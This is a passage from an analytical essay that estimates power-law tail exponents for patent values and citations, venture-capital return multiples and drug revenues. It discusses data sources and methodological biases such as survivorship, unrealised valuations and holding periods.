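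The gap between the exponents for money and citations is much larger than any of these differences. Both exponents can be right if citations grow much more slowly than value. By the rule for royalties, if citations are proportional to value raised to the power b, their exponent is 0.7/b, which is 3 when b is 0.23 and 5 when b is 0.14. A patent worth ten times as much as another would then receive only 1.4 to 1.7 times as many citations. The true relationship could be even weaker, because differences in citations unrelated to value can make the citation tail heavier but not lighter.

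Other evidence also suggests that citations are only weakly related to value. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*, compared citations with stock-market estimates of value for 1.4 million patents. Among patents from the same year and technology class, those with ten times the estimated value had about 13% more citations. Among patents that also belonged to the same company, they had about 21% more. In the European survey, Gambardella and colleagues found that citations and three other common indicators explained only 2.7% of the variance in value. Accounting for country and technology as well raised this to only 11.3%.

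A patent can be cited often and still be worth little to its owner. In 2001 IBM received a patent on a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane toilet. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) reports that it collected 21 citations, enough to put it in the top fifth of patents granted that year. IBM later stopped paying the renewal fees.

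A citation mostly records that a later invention is technically related to an earlier one. It may not show that the later inventor knew of the earlier patent, because patent examiners and lawyers add many of the citations, as Sanditov points out. Patent office practices also seem to affect the exponent, since Silverberg and Verspagen found significantly lower citation exponents in the US than in Europe. A patent's citations are also limited in practice by the number of later patents that build on it. This limit does not apply to profits, since one drug can earn a thousand times as much as another by selling to more patients.

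Citation exponents of 3 to 5 imply that citation counts have a finite mean and variance, but they are not evidence that patent values have either.

### Stock-market reactions

Kogan and colleagues estimated the value of 1.8 million patents granted to listed US companies between 1926 and 2010. Their method has five steps.

1. Take the company's share return from the Tuesday on which the patent office issues the patent to the Thursday, and subtract the market's return.
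2. Assume that what remains is the sum of two parts. One is the patent's value as a fraction of the company's, which follows the positive half of a normal distribution. The other is unrelated news, which follows an ordinary normal distribution.
3. Estimate how much of the variation comes from patents. Returns vary only slightly more on days with a patent than on others, which gives a share of about 1.45%.
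4. Calculate the expected size of the patent's part, given the observed return, and multiply it by the company's market value.
5. Divide the result equally among all patents that the company received that day. Then multiply by 2.27, because investors had already expected the patent with a probability of about 56%.

The mean value is $10.4 million and the median $3.2 million, in 1982 dollars. The top tenth starts at $22 million and the top hundredth at $121 million. Over that range, values 5.5 times larger are ten times rarer, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.35. The method cannot establish that the mean is finite, despite the huge sample and an exponent above 1.

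Amazon's patent on generating recommendations from electronic shopping carts, granted in November 2001, shows why. Amazon's shares rose by 34% in two days, adding $900 million to its market value. Suppose that unrelated news moves a company's shares over three days with a standard deviation of 10%. The formula then attributes about 1.16% of the company's value to the patent if the shares rise by 34%, and 0.96% if they do not move. So little of the variation comes from patents that even a 34% jump raises the estimate by only 0.2 percentage points.

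Most of the spread in dollar values therefore comes from differences in company size and in how many patents companies receive on the same day. The fraction of company value that the formula attributes to a patent is four times as high at the 99th percentile (1.07%) as at the median (0.27%), while the dollar value is 38 times as high. The exponent of 1.35 thus largely reflects differences between listed companies.

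Arora and colleagues show more generally that these estimates must be less spread out than the true values, because each is an expected value given a noisy signal. In their simulations, the variance of the estimates was about a tenth of the variance of the true values, and the largest values shrank towards the mean. The 2024 version of their paper reports that the mean is estimated correctly. Dividing value equally among patents issued on the same day must compress the tail further, since it gives a worthless patent and a blockbuster the same value.

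Kogan and colleagues also tried other assumptions about the distribution of patent values, including a truncated Cauchy distribution. The Cauchy has a tail exponent of one, which implies an infinite mean, whereas a normal distribution has a thinner tail than any power law. Yet the estimates from the Cauchy and another alternative had correlations of 84% to 89% with the original ones. Share prices apparently contain too little information about individual patents to distinguish an infinite-mean tail from a very thin one.

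Even perfect stock-market estimates would differ from survey answers. Investors value a patent on the day it is granted, before they know whether it will succeed, while survey respondents value it in hindsight. If a thousand patents each had one chance in a thousand of earning a billion dollars, investors would value each at a million dollars. Respondents surveyed twenty years later would report that about one was worth a billion dollars and the rest nothing.

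### Patents, linked patents and companies

The exponent also depends on what researchers count as one observation. O'Neale and Hendy (2018), in *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation*, studied the number of European patent applications per applicant in each of 22 countries. They describe the density exponents as mostly between 2 and 2.5, although ten of the 22 are below 2. Subtracting one gives tail exponents from 0.66 for Japan, where a power law fits badly, to 1.37 for Poland, with 0.87 for the US.

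The US figure matches the one for the value of German patents only by coincidence. It describes how unequally applicants share the total number of patents, whatever each patent is worth. The average number of patents per applicant also can't really be infinite, because nobody can hold more patents than exist. The 55,539 US applicants had about 12 each on average.

The two kinds of inequality combine in the value of a company's whole patent collection. Suppose the value of single patents has an exponent of 0.7 and does not depend on how many patents the owner has. The total value of n patents then grows as n^(1/0.7), so a collection worth ten times as much typically takes only five times as many patents (10^0.7). In the US, applicants with five times as many patents are about four times rarer (5^0.87). Collections worth ten times as much are therefore also about four times rarer, which gives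 an exponent of 0.61, the product of 0.7 and 0.87. In Italy, the exponent for patents per applicant is 1.21, so the average number of patents is finite and the exponent for collections stays at 0.7.

Combining a fixed number of patents instead leaves the tail exponent unchanged but usually lowers the top tenth's share of total value in a sample of moderate size. A bundle of ten independent patents is about ten times as likely as a single patent to exceed any very high value, but this probability falls with the same power as the value rises. The top tenth's share is usually smaller because ordinary bundles differ from one another less than ordinary patents do. Scherer and colleagues suggest such bundling as one reason why profits were less concentrated among drugs than among patents, since several patents often protect one drug.

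The sets of linked patents in the InnoS&T survey vary in size, as companies' patent collections do. If we assume a lognormal distribution, the exponent for the top tenth of sets is 0.88, slightly lower than the 0.92 for the average patent in a set.

The number of patents is also easier to influence than the value of each one. In the PatVal-EU data, Gambardella and colleagues estimated that doubling the months of work spent on a patent raises its value by only about 3%. Doubling the work on a set of connected patents raises the set's value by 15 to 18%, mostly because the extra work produces more patents.

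## Startup investments and exits

Investors price a startup each time they buy new shares in it, so estimates for startups depend less on opinion than survey values for patents do. But researchers can use these prices to measure three different payoffs, and each can have its own tail exponent. A company's exit value is what the whole company is worth when it goes public or someone buys it. An investor's return multiple is what one investment paid back, or its current valuation, divided by the amount invested. A fund's return combines all its investments, usually after fees.

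### Exit value, return multiple and fund return

*The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (Cochrane, 2004) gives an example in which the growth in a company's value differs from its investors' multiple. Investors put $10 million into a company that is worth $20 million after the investment, so they own half. The company later goes public, raises another $50 million from new shareholders, and is worth $100 million afterwards. The early investors now own a quarter, worth $25 million. The company's value has risen fivefold, but the early investors' multiple is 2.5.

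The multiple also depends on when an investor sells. The European Investment Fund (EIF), a public backer of European venture funds, gives the example of Tiscali, an Italian internet company. Its shares rose more than sixteenfold in the six months after it went public in 1999 and later collapsed. One early seller made over 100 times the original investment, while another investor who sold 18 months later made about 2.5 times.

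Exit values and multiples have the same tail exponent if entry prices vary only within limits and are unrelated to how companies turn out. If investors pay more for companies that later do well, multiples are less unequal than exit values. Suppose every tenfold difference in exit value comes with a twofold difference in entry price. Multiples then differ by a factor of five, and an exponent of 0.90 for exit values becomes 0.90/log₁₀ 5, or 1.29, for multiples.

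Entry prices seem to reflect prospects. Othman (2025), in *Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?*, sorted the first funding rounds of more than 6,000 startups by valuation and found no clear relation between price and the chance of a tenfold return. If more expensive companies were just as likely to return ten times the investment, they must have ended up worth more, roughly in proportion to their price. A tail exponent estimated from exit values is therefore a poor substitute for one estimated from return multiples.

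Evidence about companies themselves also doesn't single out a power law. Crawford, Aguinis and colleagues (2015), in *Power law distributions in entrepreneurship*, examined more than 12,000 young firms and found that 48 of 49 variables, such as revenue and revenue growth, fitted a power law better than a normal distribution. This is a weak test, because a lognormal would also fit better than a normal distribution. Giuliani (2022), in *Power-law distributions and Venture Capital Investors’ Behaviour*, analysed total funding, exit value and return multiple separately for American and European startups, and found that a power law did not always describe them.

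Fund returns are less unequal than returns on single investments because each fund averages over many investments. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, tested whether investors' choices matter beyond this averaging. They replaced each company in real portfolios from Crunchbase, a database of announced funding rounds, with a random one from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real portfolios reached high multiples no more often than the random ones. If this result holds, the distribution of returns on single investments and the number of investments per fund largely determine how unequal fund returns are before fees.

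However, Knicker and colleagues had no company valuations, so they could not calculate investment returns. They instead divided the amount a startup raised in its next round by the amount it raised in the current one. A startup that raised $5 million and then $20 million counts as a fourfold gain, whatever happened to its share price. One that raised nothing for three years counts as zero, even if it had become profitable and needed no more money. Each multiple also covers only one step, such as from the seed round (usually the first from outside investors) to the larger Series A round. Gains compound over several steps, so three tenfold steps make a thousandfold gain. The study therefore cannot provide a tail exponent for a seed investor's final multiple.

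### Counting the winners

Scherer and colleagues fitted slopes of 0.97 and 0.90 to roughly the top two-fifths of the startup investments in two early samples. Several later sources report how many investments exceeded certain multiples, which is enough to estimate the exponent roughly.

EIF followed 3,592 European investments made between 1996 and 2015, of which 2,065 had ended. About 70% of those had returned less than they cost. About 17% returned between 1.2 and 5 times the investment, and 4% returned more than 5 times. Multiples above 1.2 were therefore about 5.25 times as common as those above 5, which gives an exponent of log 5.25 / log (5/1.2), or 1.16. Because the percentages are rounded, the exponent could be anywhere from 1.08 to 1.26. EIF found that a power law fitted multiples above 2.35, but other curves fitted just as well.

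European investors reported much better results in a survey of 885 of them, described in Manigart's *45% of European VC investments fail or do not secure high returns*. In the survey, 45% of investments failed or returned less than twice their cost, and 9% returned more than ten times their cost. The same calculation gives an exponent of 1.12. The two sources therefore differ sharply in how often investments succeed, but their exponents are nearly the same. We should expect this if the survey respondents forgot failures, because failures do not affect the exponent.

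Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, cite data from Horsley Bridge, an American fund of funds, on more than 7,000 investments between 1985 and 2014. The 6% that returned at least ten times their cost produced 60% of total returns. If all the investments were the same size, these winners' average multiple was ten times the overall average. An overall average of 3 would put the winners' average at 30, which implies an exponent of 1.5 if multiples above 10 follow a Pareto distribution. An overall average of 2 would imply an exponent of 2. This method cannot give an exponent below one, however, because it matches a sample average, which is always finite, to a theoretical mean, which is infinite for such exponents.

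The share of investments that make money is sometimes modeled with the same power law. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the venture firm Moonfire, recommends simulating early-stage investments with a density exponent of 2.05 and a minimum multiple of 0.35. The tail exponent is then 1.05, so the share of simulated investments that return more than they cost is 0.35^1.05, or 33%. The recommendation is based partly on a study by another venture firm, Correlation Ventures, of over 21,000 investments from 2004 to 2013.

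| Return multiple | Share above it, model | Share above it, Correlation Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The model comes close at both ends of the range but predicts too few investments with multiples above 5 and above 10. No single exponent would fit, because the exponent is 0.94 between multiples of 1 and 10 and 1.43 between 10 and 50. The sample is too large for chance to explain the difference. This suggests that the slopes below one in the early samples describe moderately successful investments better than the most successful ones, which matter most for whether a mean exists.

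The model's mean is also implausible. With a tail exponent of 1.05 and a minimum of 0.35, the average multiple is 0.35 × 1.05/0.05, or 7.35, whereas the European exits returned only 1.16 times the money invested in them. Most of the model's average comes from multiples never observed in these data. Capping multiples at 1,000 lowers the average to about 2.7, and capping them at 50 lowers it to 1.9. Farina and colleagues added caps like these to their simulations. With a cap of 50, the chance of doubling a fund's money rose until the fund held about 40 investments and then declined, because a large portfolio's return settles near the average, which is below 2 with this cap.

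### AngelList's two results

AngelList is an American platform where people invest in startups together. Its researcher Abe Othman published two estimates six months apart, one with an infinite mean and the other with a finite mean.

*Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) used seven years of deals on AngelList to model how winning investments grow. Growth is fastest in the first year after the seed round and slows after that. According to an interview with Othman, *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (Kauffman Fellows, 2019), a company can expect to grow about as much in its third and fourth years together as in its first. Seed investors benefit from the fastest growth and have the most time for gains to compound. The longer growth continues, the further the best companies pull ahead of the others. In the fitted model, the mean return on seed investments becomes infinite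 after a little over five years.

The model covers only investments that made money, but Othman points out that the result holds whether 10% or 90% of all investments lose money. The result does not extend to later rounds. Reynolds, in *AngelList Research*, quotes the full report as finding that the cost of missing a winner in those rounds is "bounded", because growth is slower by then and has less time to compound.

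*What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) fits a power law directly to return multiples. The sample was 1,808 investments made before the Series C round that were at least a year old and had either ended or changed in valuation. The fit used only the investments that had gained value. The density exponent was about 2.3, so the tail exponent is about 1.3 and the mean is finite. Othman notes that a density exponent below 2 would have had the "unsettling implication" that any early-stage investment is worth making at any price.

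The post gives no standard error. If the investments were independent and the tail followed a power law exactly, a 95% confidence interval around 1.3 would exclude 1 as long as the tail held at least 73 investments. A sample of 1,808 probably has that many in its tail, so random error is unlikely to explain why the two results differ.

The holding period probably explains much of the difference. The model's mean becomes infinite only after five years, whereas the 1,808 investments had to be at least one year old by June 2019, and the platform had been syndicating deals for only about seven years. The second sample also included Series A and Series B investments, for which the model predicts lighter tails. If seed investments had an exponent of 0.9 and the others 1.5, the seed investments would eventually dominate the far tail of a mixed sample, but an exponent fitted to 1,808 cases would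 fall somewhere between the two. The first result is also an extrapolation from a model, and Koh and Othman acknowledge that it came from theory fitted to AngelList data, not from a direct empirical study.

The two results are therefore compatible. The first is a prediction of what happens if seed investments keep growing as the model assumes, while the second is better evidence about the multiples AngelList investors had achieved by 2019.

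Koh and Othman tried to test that prediction with the portfolios of 10,665 AngelList investors. If returns have a finite mean, holding more investments should not raise the average return. In their data, each additional company was associated with an average return about 0.07 percentage points a year higher. They took this as evidence for an infinite mean, though they conceded that better investors might make more investments.

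But their measure of return would produce this pattern even if the mean were finite, because they averaged annual rates of return instead of multiples. Suppose one investment is lost and another returns 32 times its cost after five years. If two people hold one each, they earn −100% and +100% a year, an average of zero. If they each hold half of both instead, they each get 16 times their money, or 74% a year. The average annual return is higher even though the average multiple is 16 in both cases.

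In the 2025 article, Othman later restricted the infinite-mean claim to winners among "credible" seed deals, arguing that the potential exits of weaker startups shrink faster than their prices. In the 2019 interview, Othman defined credible deals as those that had historically won on AngelList, and admitted that this gives investors no guidance about new deals. An investor who buys every available deal may therefore be drawing partly from a distribution with a finite mean.

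AngelList also has a commercial interest in the question. It typically takes 20% of the gains on each investment, and it has offered a fund that spreads money over many startups, usually with a minimum investment of $125,000. An infinite mean would be a strong argument for investing in such a fund. The investor Tyler Tringas raised a different objection to the 2019 report, which is that AngelList attracts people who want to back the next Uber or Airbnb. Such investors push companies to spend heavily and grow fast, which makes both huge successes and failures more likely. The exponent may therefore depend partly on how investors treat startups.

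### Cochrane's correction for missing prices

A startup gets a new valuation mainly when it raises money, goes public or is acquired, and all of these are more likely when it is doing well. Cochrane had data on 16,613 funding rounds in 7,765 American companies from 1987 to June 2000. About 21% of the rounds had led to a public offering and 20% to an acquisition, while 46% were in companies that were still private and only 9% were in companies that had gone out of business. Because prices were missing for many of the exits too, returns were available for only about a fifth of all rounds.

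Cochrane explains the problem with an extreme case. Suppose every company goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Then every measured return is tenfold, and we can't use the measurements to estimate the average investment's return. But we can learn from the timing of the exits. If a tenth of the companies go public within a year, then a tenth of all companies grew at least tenfold in that year. Cochrane's method generalises this idea.

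1. Start each investment at $1 and let its value grow by a random percentage each quarter, following a lognormal distribution.
2. Let the chance of an exit rise smoothly with the value, and the chance of going out of business rise as the value falls.
3. Calculate how likely each possible outcome is at each age, including remaining private.
4. Choose the growth rate, the volatility and the other parameters that make the observed outcomes most likely.

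Exits and failures in the data were spread over many years. If typical growth had been strongly positive or negative, nearly all the companies would soon have gone public or failed. Typical growth must therefore have been small and the volatility large.

| | Measured returns, up to the exit | Corrected estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log return | 108% | 15% |
| Standard deviation of log return | 135% | 89% |
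| Mean return | 698% | 59% |
| Standard deviation of return | 3,282% | 107% |

Part of the fall in the mean return comes from switching from total to annual returns, but most of the change in interpretation comes from the correction. The corrected mean log return is about the same as the 15.9% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies over the same years. The mean return is much higher than the mean log return because the returns are volatile. As with any lognormal distribution, half the variance of the logarithm adds to the growth of the average, so a few very successful investments raise the average far above the typical result.

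Cochrane's mean is finite because the method assumes a lognormal distribution. The method also gives less weight to the observations most informative about the tail. It allows for data errors, with an estimated probability of about 10%, and treats some of the largest gains and losses as such errors. Cochrane also excluded four returns above 30,000% after checking them by hand and finding that the database had missed intermediate funding rounds. These steps were reasonable, because a missed round makes new investment look like profit (the database had missed all but the first round of Yahoo). But they mean that the estimate cannot rule out a power law among the largest multiples.

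An estimated tail exponent near one can easily arise even when the mean is finite, as the lognormal shows. Cochrane found that the measured returns were close to lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1.35 in logarithms. On a large sample from that distribution, the Hill estimator would give an exponent of 1.04 for the top two-fifths, about as heavy a tail as in the early samples, and 1.56 for the top tenth.

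Holding periods have an even larger effect. If the logarithm of annual growth has a standard deviation of 0.89 and each year is independent, the standard deviation after T years is 0.89√T. The Hill estimate for the top tenth would then be 2.4 after one year, 1.4 after three, 1.06 after five and 0.75 after ten. It would fall below one after about five and a half years, close to when the mean becomes infinite in AngelList's model. In this calculation, however, the mean is always finite. The calculation also assumes that no company exits or fails. In Cochrane's data, the spread of measured total returns hardly grew with age, because successful companies kept leaving the sample.

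The same assumptions weaken one of Othman's arguments against a lognormal. In the 2020 fit, the lognormal began to diverge from the data at a multiple of about 10, and it made a return as high as the best investment's, over 100 times its cost, virtually impossible. But that lognormal was fitted to fairly recent investments. A lognormal with Cochrane's corrected figures implies that about 2.6% of investments would exceed 100 times their cost after five years.

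AngelList's sample may also have the bias that Cochrane corrected, since it includes only investments that had ended or changed in valuation. If, within the range of the fit, startups with a multiple ten times higher are twice as likely to be included, a true exponent of 1.6 would appear as 1.3. The bias disappears at multiples so high that nearly every company has a new valuation, so a higher cut-off would reduce it.

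The same problem is worse in other databases. According to Othman's 2025 article, the data company PitchBook often adds a startup's seed round only after the startup has become known. Failures are hard to count in any source. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that Ewens (2009) updated Cochrane's method and found that 60% of private equity investments had negative returns. Cochrane's database linked 9% of funding rounds to companies that had gone out of business. The two figures measure different things, since an investor can lose money on a company that survives.

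### Valuations before anyone has sold

Most of AngelList's multiples are partly or entirely unrealised. The platform values a company at the price of its latest funding round. If there has been no new round, it keeps the valuation at cost or lowers it at its discretion. So a failing startup's valuation can stay at the purchase price for years, while a successful startup's valuation rises with each round.

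The price of a new round can also overstate what older shares are worth. New investors often have the right to be paid first if the company is sold for a low price, and AngelList's valuations ignore such terms. Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan cite earlier research showing that later-stage valuations are biased upward by every measure of return from a funding round to an exit. If the bias is proportionally larger for the most valuable companies, the estimated tail is too heavy.

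Valuations also move together, so standard errors that assume independent observations are too small. In *Is Venture Capital Intrinsically Cyclical?*, Othman (2026) calculated the monthly value of a portfolio with $1 in each of almost 1,500 seed investments made from 2015 to 2017. Only about 23% of each month's change was new, and the rest continued the changes of the previous two months. Othman concludes that venture returns depend heavily on the year of investment. A multiple of 3 after three years was good but not exceptional for a startup funded in 2015, and excellent for one funded in 2021. An exponent estimated from several years of investments therefore mixes good and bad periods as well as short and long holding periods.

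### The AI valuations of 2025 and 2026

The very high valuations of AI companies worsen all these problems. The startup exponents described here were fitted to data that end before 2025, but we can work out how such companies would affect a new estimate.

Othman's portfolio of almost 1,500 seed investments reached about five times its 2018 value. It does not include Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Othman notes that companies like Anthropic now account for a huge fraction of the remaining value on the platform. If all investments had the same starting value, adding one that returned 5,000 times its cost would raise the portfolio's average multiple from 5 to 8.3. Koh and Othman cite roughly that return for the earliest investment in Uber.

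The exponent changes much less than the average. If 200 investments have multiples above 2 and a Hill estimate of 1.30, adding the one with a multiple of 5,000 lowers the estimate to 1.24. That change is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.09. One AI investment can therefore raise the average by two-thirds without providing much evidence that the mean is infinite. Leaving it out would likewise distort the estimated average far more than the estimated exponent.

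A boom that affects many companies can change the exponent more. If all valuations and the cut-off double, the exponent stays the same. But if the boom favours the leaders, so that companies that were worth ten times as much as others are now worth twenty times as much, an exponent of 1.30 falls to 1.00, the threshold for an infinite mean. If the leaders later lose this advantage, it returns to 1.30. Both changes could happen without any company selling more products, and we couldn't infer from them which exponent will hold when investors eventually sell.

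Recent funding data are consistent with such an uneven boom but do not measure it directly. Founder Collective's *The Power Law Has Gone Fractal*, citing Silicon Valley Bank, reports that the top 1% of deals received about 33% of venture capital in 2025. Around 24 companies, largely in AI infrastructure, raised rounds of at least $1 billion. These figures show how concentrated investment was, but not how concentrated returns will be. Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026) found that nearly 90% of later-stage rounds in the first quarter of 2026 raised the company's valuation, but that percentage excludes companies that could not raise money.

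For investors who buy in now, high prices reduce the multiple from any given exit. Walker (2026), in *The Hottest Part of Seed Is a Great Way to Lose Money*, reports that the median valuation among the most expensive 5% of seed rounds rose from $62 million to $174 million in a year. Even if it never issues another share, a company bought at the later price has to reach $17.4 billion to return 100 times the investment, compared with $6.2 billion at the earlier price.

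If company values have a cap, the entry price also determines the largest multiple an investor can earn. Suppose no company can be worth more than $10 trillion. An investor who buys at a valuation of $10 million could then make at most a million times the investment, one who buys at $174 million about 57,000 times, and one who buys into an established AI company at $100 billion 100 times. A few enormous AI companies could therefore make exit values more unequal, while the people who invested in them late would earn limited multiples.

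## Drug revenues and film grosses

Estimates of the tail exponent for drugs and films tend to be above one, which implies a finite mean, but the evidence for drugs is thin. Scherer and colleagues estimated slopes of 1.22 for drugs of the 1970s and 1.36 for drugs of the 1980s, neither of which excludes an exponent of one. Both estimates also depend on how the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon converted sales into profits.

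### How sales became profits

In *A New Look at the Returns and Risks to Pharmaceutical R&D*, Grabowski and Vernon (1990) asked whether new drugs earn back the cost of research. They studied 100 drugs introduced in the US between 1970 and 1979, excluding cancer drugs and those developed by universities and other nonprofit institutions. They had sales data for each drug but no profit data, so they estimated profits in six steps.

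1. Take the drug's US sales up to 1986, which cover between 8 and 17 years.
2. Project sales for the rest of a 25-year life, assuming that generic competitors take 60% of them within five years of the patent's expiry.
3. Multiply by 1.9 to include sales in other countries.
4. Multiply by the drug industry's average profit margin before research costs. The margin varies by year, from 33% in the late 1970s to 40% in the mid-1980s, but not by drug.
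5. Subtract launch advertising, factories, working capital and tax.
6. Discount the result to the year of launch at 9% a year.

The average drug was worth $83.5 million in 1986 dollars, barely more than the average research cost of $81 million. Drugs in the top tenth averaged $457 million, and only the best 30 or so covered the average research cost. Leaving out Tagamet, an ulcer drug, lowers the average by 14%, so it must have been worth about $1.2 billion, or 15% of the total. Drugs introduced between 1980 and 1984 did somewhat better, earning an average of $22 million more than they cost, in 1990 dollars, according to Grabowski and Vernon's *Returns to R&D on new drug introductions in the 1980s* (1994).

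Because the estimates use the same margin for all drugs in a given year, estimated profits are about as unequal as sales. Scherer and colleagues warn that this understates the inequality if best-selling drugs have higher margins, which they consider plausible. If one drug sells ten times as much as another and has a margin of 50% rather than 40%, it earns 12.5 times as much profit. An exponent of 1.22 for sales then becomes 1.22/log₁₀ 12.5, or 1.11, for profits. This effect must weaken among the very best sellers, because no margin can exceed 100%. Using the same multiplier for all drugs' foreign sales may also hide some inequality, since not every drug sells equally well abroad.

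### A lower estimate from the same drugs

*Economy of scales in R&D with block-busters* (Sornette, 2000) gives a very different exponent for Grabowski and Vernon's figures, about 2/3, citing an unpublished calculation. With an exponent of 2/3, doubling the number of drugs a company develops raises typical sales per drug by about 41%, which would be a strong argument for mergers between drug companies. With an exponent above one, this advantage disappears as the number of drugs grows.

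An exponent of 2/3 is hard to reconcile with the drugs of 1980–84. Under a power law with exponent α, the drug at rank r typically sells r^(−1/α) times as much as the best seller. If α were 2/3, the top tenth of about 64 drugs should sell about eight times as much as the next tenth. In Grabowski and Vernon's *The Distribution of Sales Revenues from Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2000), the top tenth had peak US sales of just over $700 million and the next tenth about $300 million, a ratio of only about 2.3.

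Sornette also disputes the finding in Scherer's *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (1998) that drug profits have a thinner tail than a power law. He argues that subtracting a fixed cost from every drug's sales bends the plot even if sales follow a power law exactly. This is true, but the objection does not apply to Grabowski and Vernon's data, because they subtracted costs in proportion to sales. Even if it did apply, correcting for fixed costs would raise the estimated exponents of 1.22 and 1.36. If sales have an exponent α and every drug has a fixed cost C, the slope of the plot at a profit of s is αs/(s + C), which is always less than α.

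### Later drugs and the 2025 best sellers

None of the later studies of drug sales considered here gives a tail exponent, but several contain enough figures for a rough calculation. For example, Grabowski and Vernon's 2000 paper cites data on 315 drugs introduced worldwide between 1986 and 1992. In 1997, 43% of them sold at least $50 million and about 10% sold at least $500 million. Raising the sales threshold tenfold thus reduced the share of drugs that met it by a factor of 4.3, which gives an exponent of 0.63.

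The table shows the same calculation for two other sets of drugs. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* covers 99 cancer drugs, and *Quantifying Market Trajectories* (Tendler, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) covers 391 drugs launched in the US between 2000 and 2023.

| Drugs | Measure | Range of sales | Rough exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315 drugs worldwide | Sales in 1997 | $50 million to $500 million | 0.63 |
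| 99 cancer drugs | Total sales up to 2017 | $5 billion to $50 billion | 0.99 |
| 391 US drugs | US sales in the best year | $462 million to $1.24 billion | 0.70 |
| 391 US drugs | US sales in the best year | $1.24 billion to $4.83 billion | 1.19 |

The exponents below one mostly describe drugs in the middle of the distribution, and the exponent is higher among drugs with larger sales. In the worldwide sample, drugs that sold at least $500 million averaged about 2.5 times that amount. If the exponent were one, the same number of drugs would typically average about five times the threshold.

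The evidence is stronger for the 391 US drugs. About 20 of them had peak sales above $4.83 billion, and the best seller reached $15.1 billion. If the tail exponent above $4.83 billion were one, each of the 20 would have a 32% chance of exceeding $15.1 billion, and the chance that none did would be less than 1 in 2,000. A lower exponent would make that chance even smaller.

However, Tendler and colleagues included only drugs with at least five years of sales. This leaves out tirzepatide (Eli Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound), which BioSpace's *J&J Reigns as Top Pharma by Revenue While Lilly Leapfrogs* dates to May 2022. If the best seller had reached $30 billion instead, the chance would be about 3%, so the conclusion would be weaker but probably still hold.

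*Sales revenues for new therapeutic agents* (Wouters, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the 25 best-selling of 361 drugs approved between 1995 and 2014 earned 38% of total sales up to 2019. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.57 would produce that share, but a lognormal with the same mean and median as the data ($15.2 billion and $6.7 billion) would produce a similar one, 42%.

Sales have become more concentrated since then, largely because of weight-loss drugs. Hardman and Co's *2025 pharma statistics* reports that the ten best-selling drugs made $198.4 billion in 2025, or 16.3% of the market, up from 12.7% in 2024. Tirzepatide led with $36.5 billion. The cancer drug Keytruda made $31.7 billion, and Ozempic and Wegovy, Novo Nordisk's two brands of the same drug, together made $31.2 billion. Keytruda ranks first in BioSpace's *Keytruda Hangs On to Best Seller Crown as GLP-1s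 Gain Ground*, which counts each brand of a drug separately.

The top three drugs made half of the top ten's sales, which is typical of a power law with an exponent of about 1.6. But with only ten drugs the standard error is about 0.7, so a range of two standard errors either side runs from about 0.2 to 3.0. The estimate is also sensitive to individual drugs, and would fall to about 1.2 if only tirzepatide's sales doubled. Its sales are growing quickly. *礼来第三季度营收243.97亿美元超预期，上调全年营收指引* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界, puts sales of Mounjaro, a brand of tirzepatide, at $10.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than a year earlier.

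A list of one year's best sellers also mixes new drugs with old ones and measures sales instead of profits, so it is weaker evidence than the data on the 391 US drugs, even though it is more recent.

### Why drugs might have lighter tails

Several patents often protect one drug. Grouping them can lower the top tenth's share but, as with other bundles of a fixed size, doesn't change the tail exponent. The exponent rises only if something limits the most successful drugs more than the others.

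The number of patients may limit a drug's sales. Tendler and colleagues describe drugs that quickly reach nearly everyone who can use them, after which sales level off. A one-time treatment can run out of patients, because those who have had it do not need it again. Companies can partly escape this limit by charging more or finding new uses. According to Grabowski and Vernon, some drugs for rare diseases became best sellers because insurers paid so much per patient, and Keytruda now has more than 40 approved uses. Obesity drugs have an unusually large number of potential patients, so they may be far from this limit.

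Patents also limit how long a drug can keep growing. *Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare* found that median annual revenue peaked in year 11 for conventional drugs and in year 12 for biologics, which are made from living cells. A successful startup can keep growing for much longer. Patent expiry can also change the exponent, because generic competitors prefer large markets and so reduce the total revenue of high-selling drugs by a larger percentage. In Grabowski and Vernon's 2000 projections, drugs selling at least $50 million a year lose about two-thirds of their sales within two years of expiry, while smaller drugs face no generic competition.

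Failure in development may have a similar effect. Grabowski and Vernon write that the most novel compounds face the greatest scientific, regulatory and commercial risks. If these compounds also have the greatest sales potential, many of the largest payoffs are never realised. For example, suppose that potential sales have an exponent of 0.9, so that sales ten times higher are 8 times rarer. If a drug with ten times the potential has half the chance of reaching the market, actual sales ten times higher are 16 times rarer, and their exponent is 1.2.

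### What happens when failures are included

All these samples contain only drugs that reached the market. Including failures would not change a true tail exponent, but it would change the average and the top tenth's share, and a simple example shows by how much.

The economist Edwin Mansfield and colleagues studied projects at 16 chemical, drug, electronics and oil companies. Scherer and colleagues report that 57% of the projects met their technical goals and that companies brought 65% of those to market, or 37% of all projects. At that rate, 100 marketed drugs would correspond to about 270 projects. If the other 170 earned nothing, the average payoff before research costs would be about $31 million per project, compared with $83.5 million per marketed drug.

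Including the failures doesn't change the exponent, because they add nothing to the number of drugs worth more than $100 million or $1 billion. But for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.22, it raises the top tenth's share from 66% to 79%, because the top tenth now contains 27 projects instead of 10.

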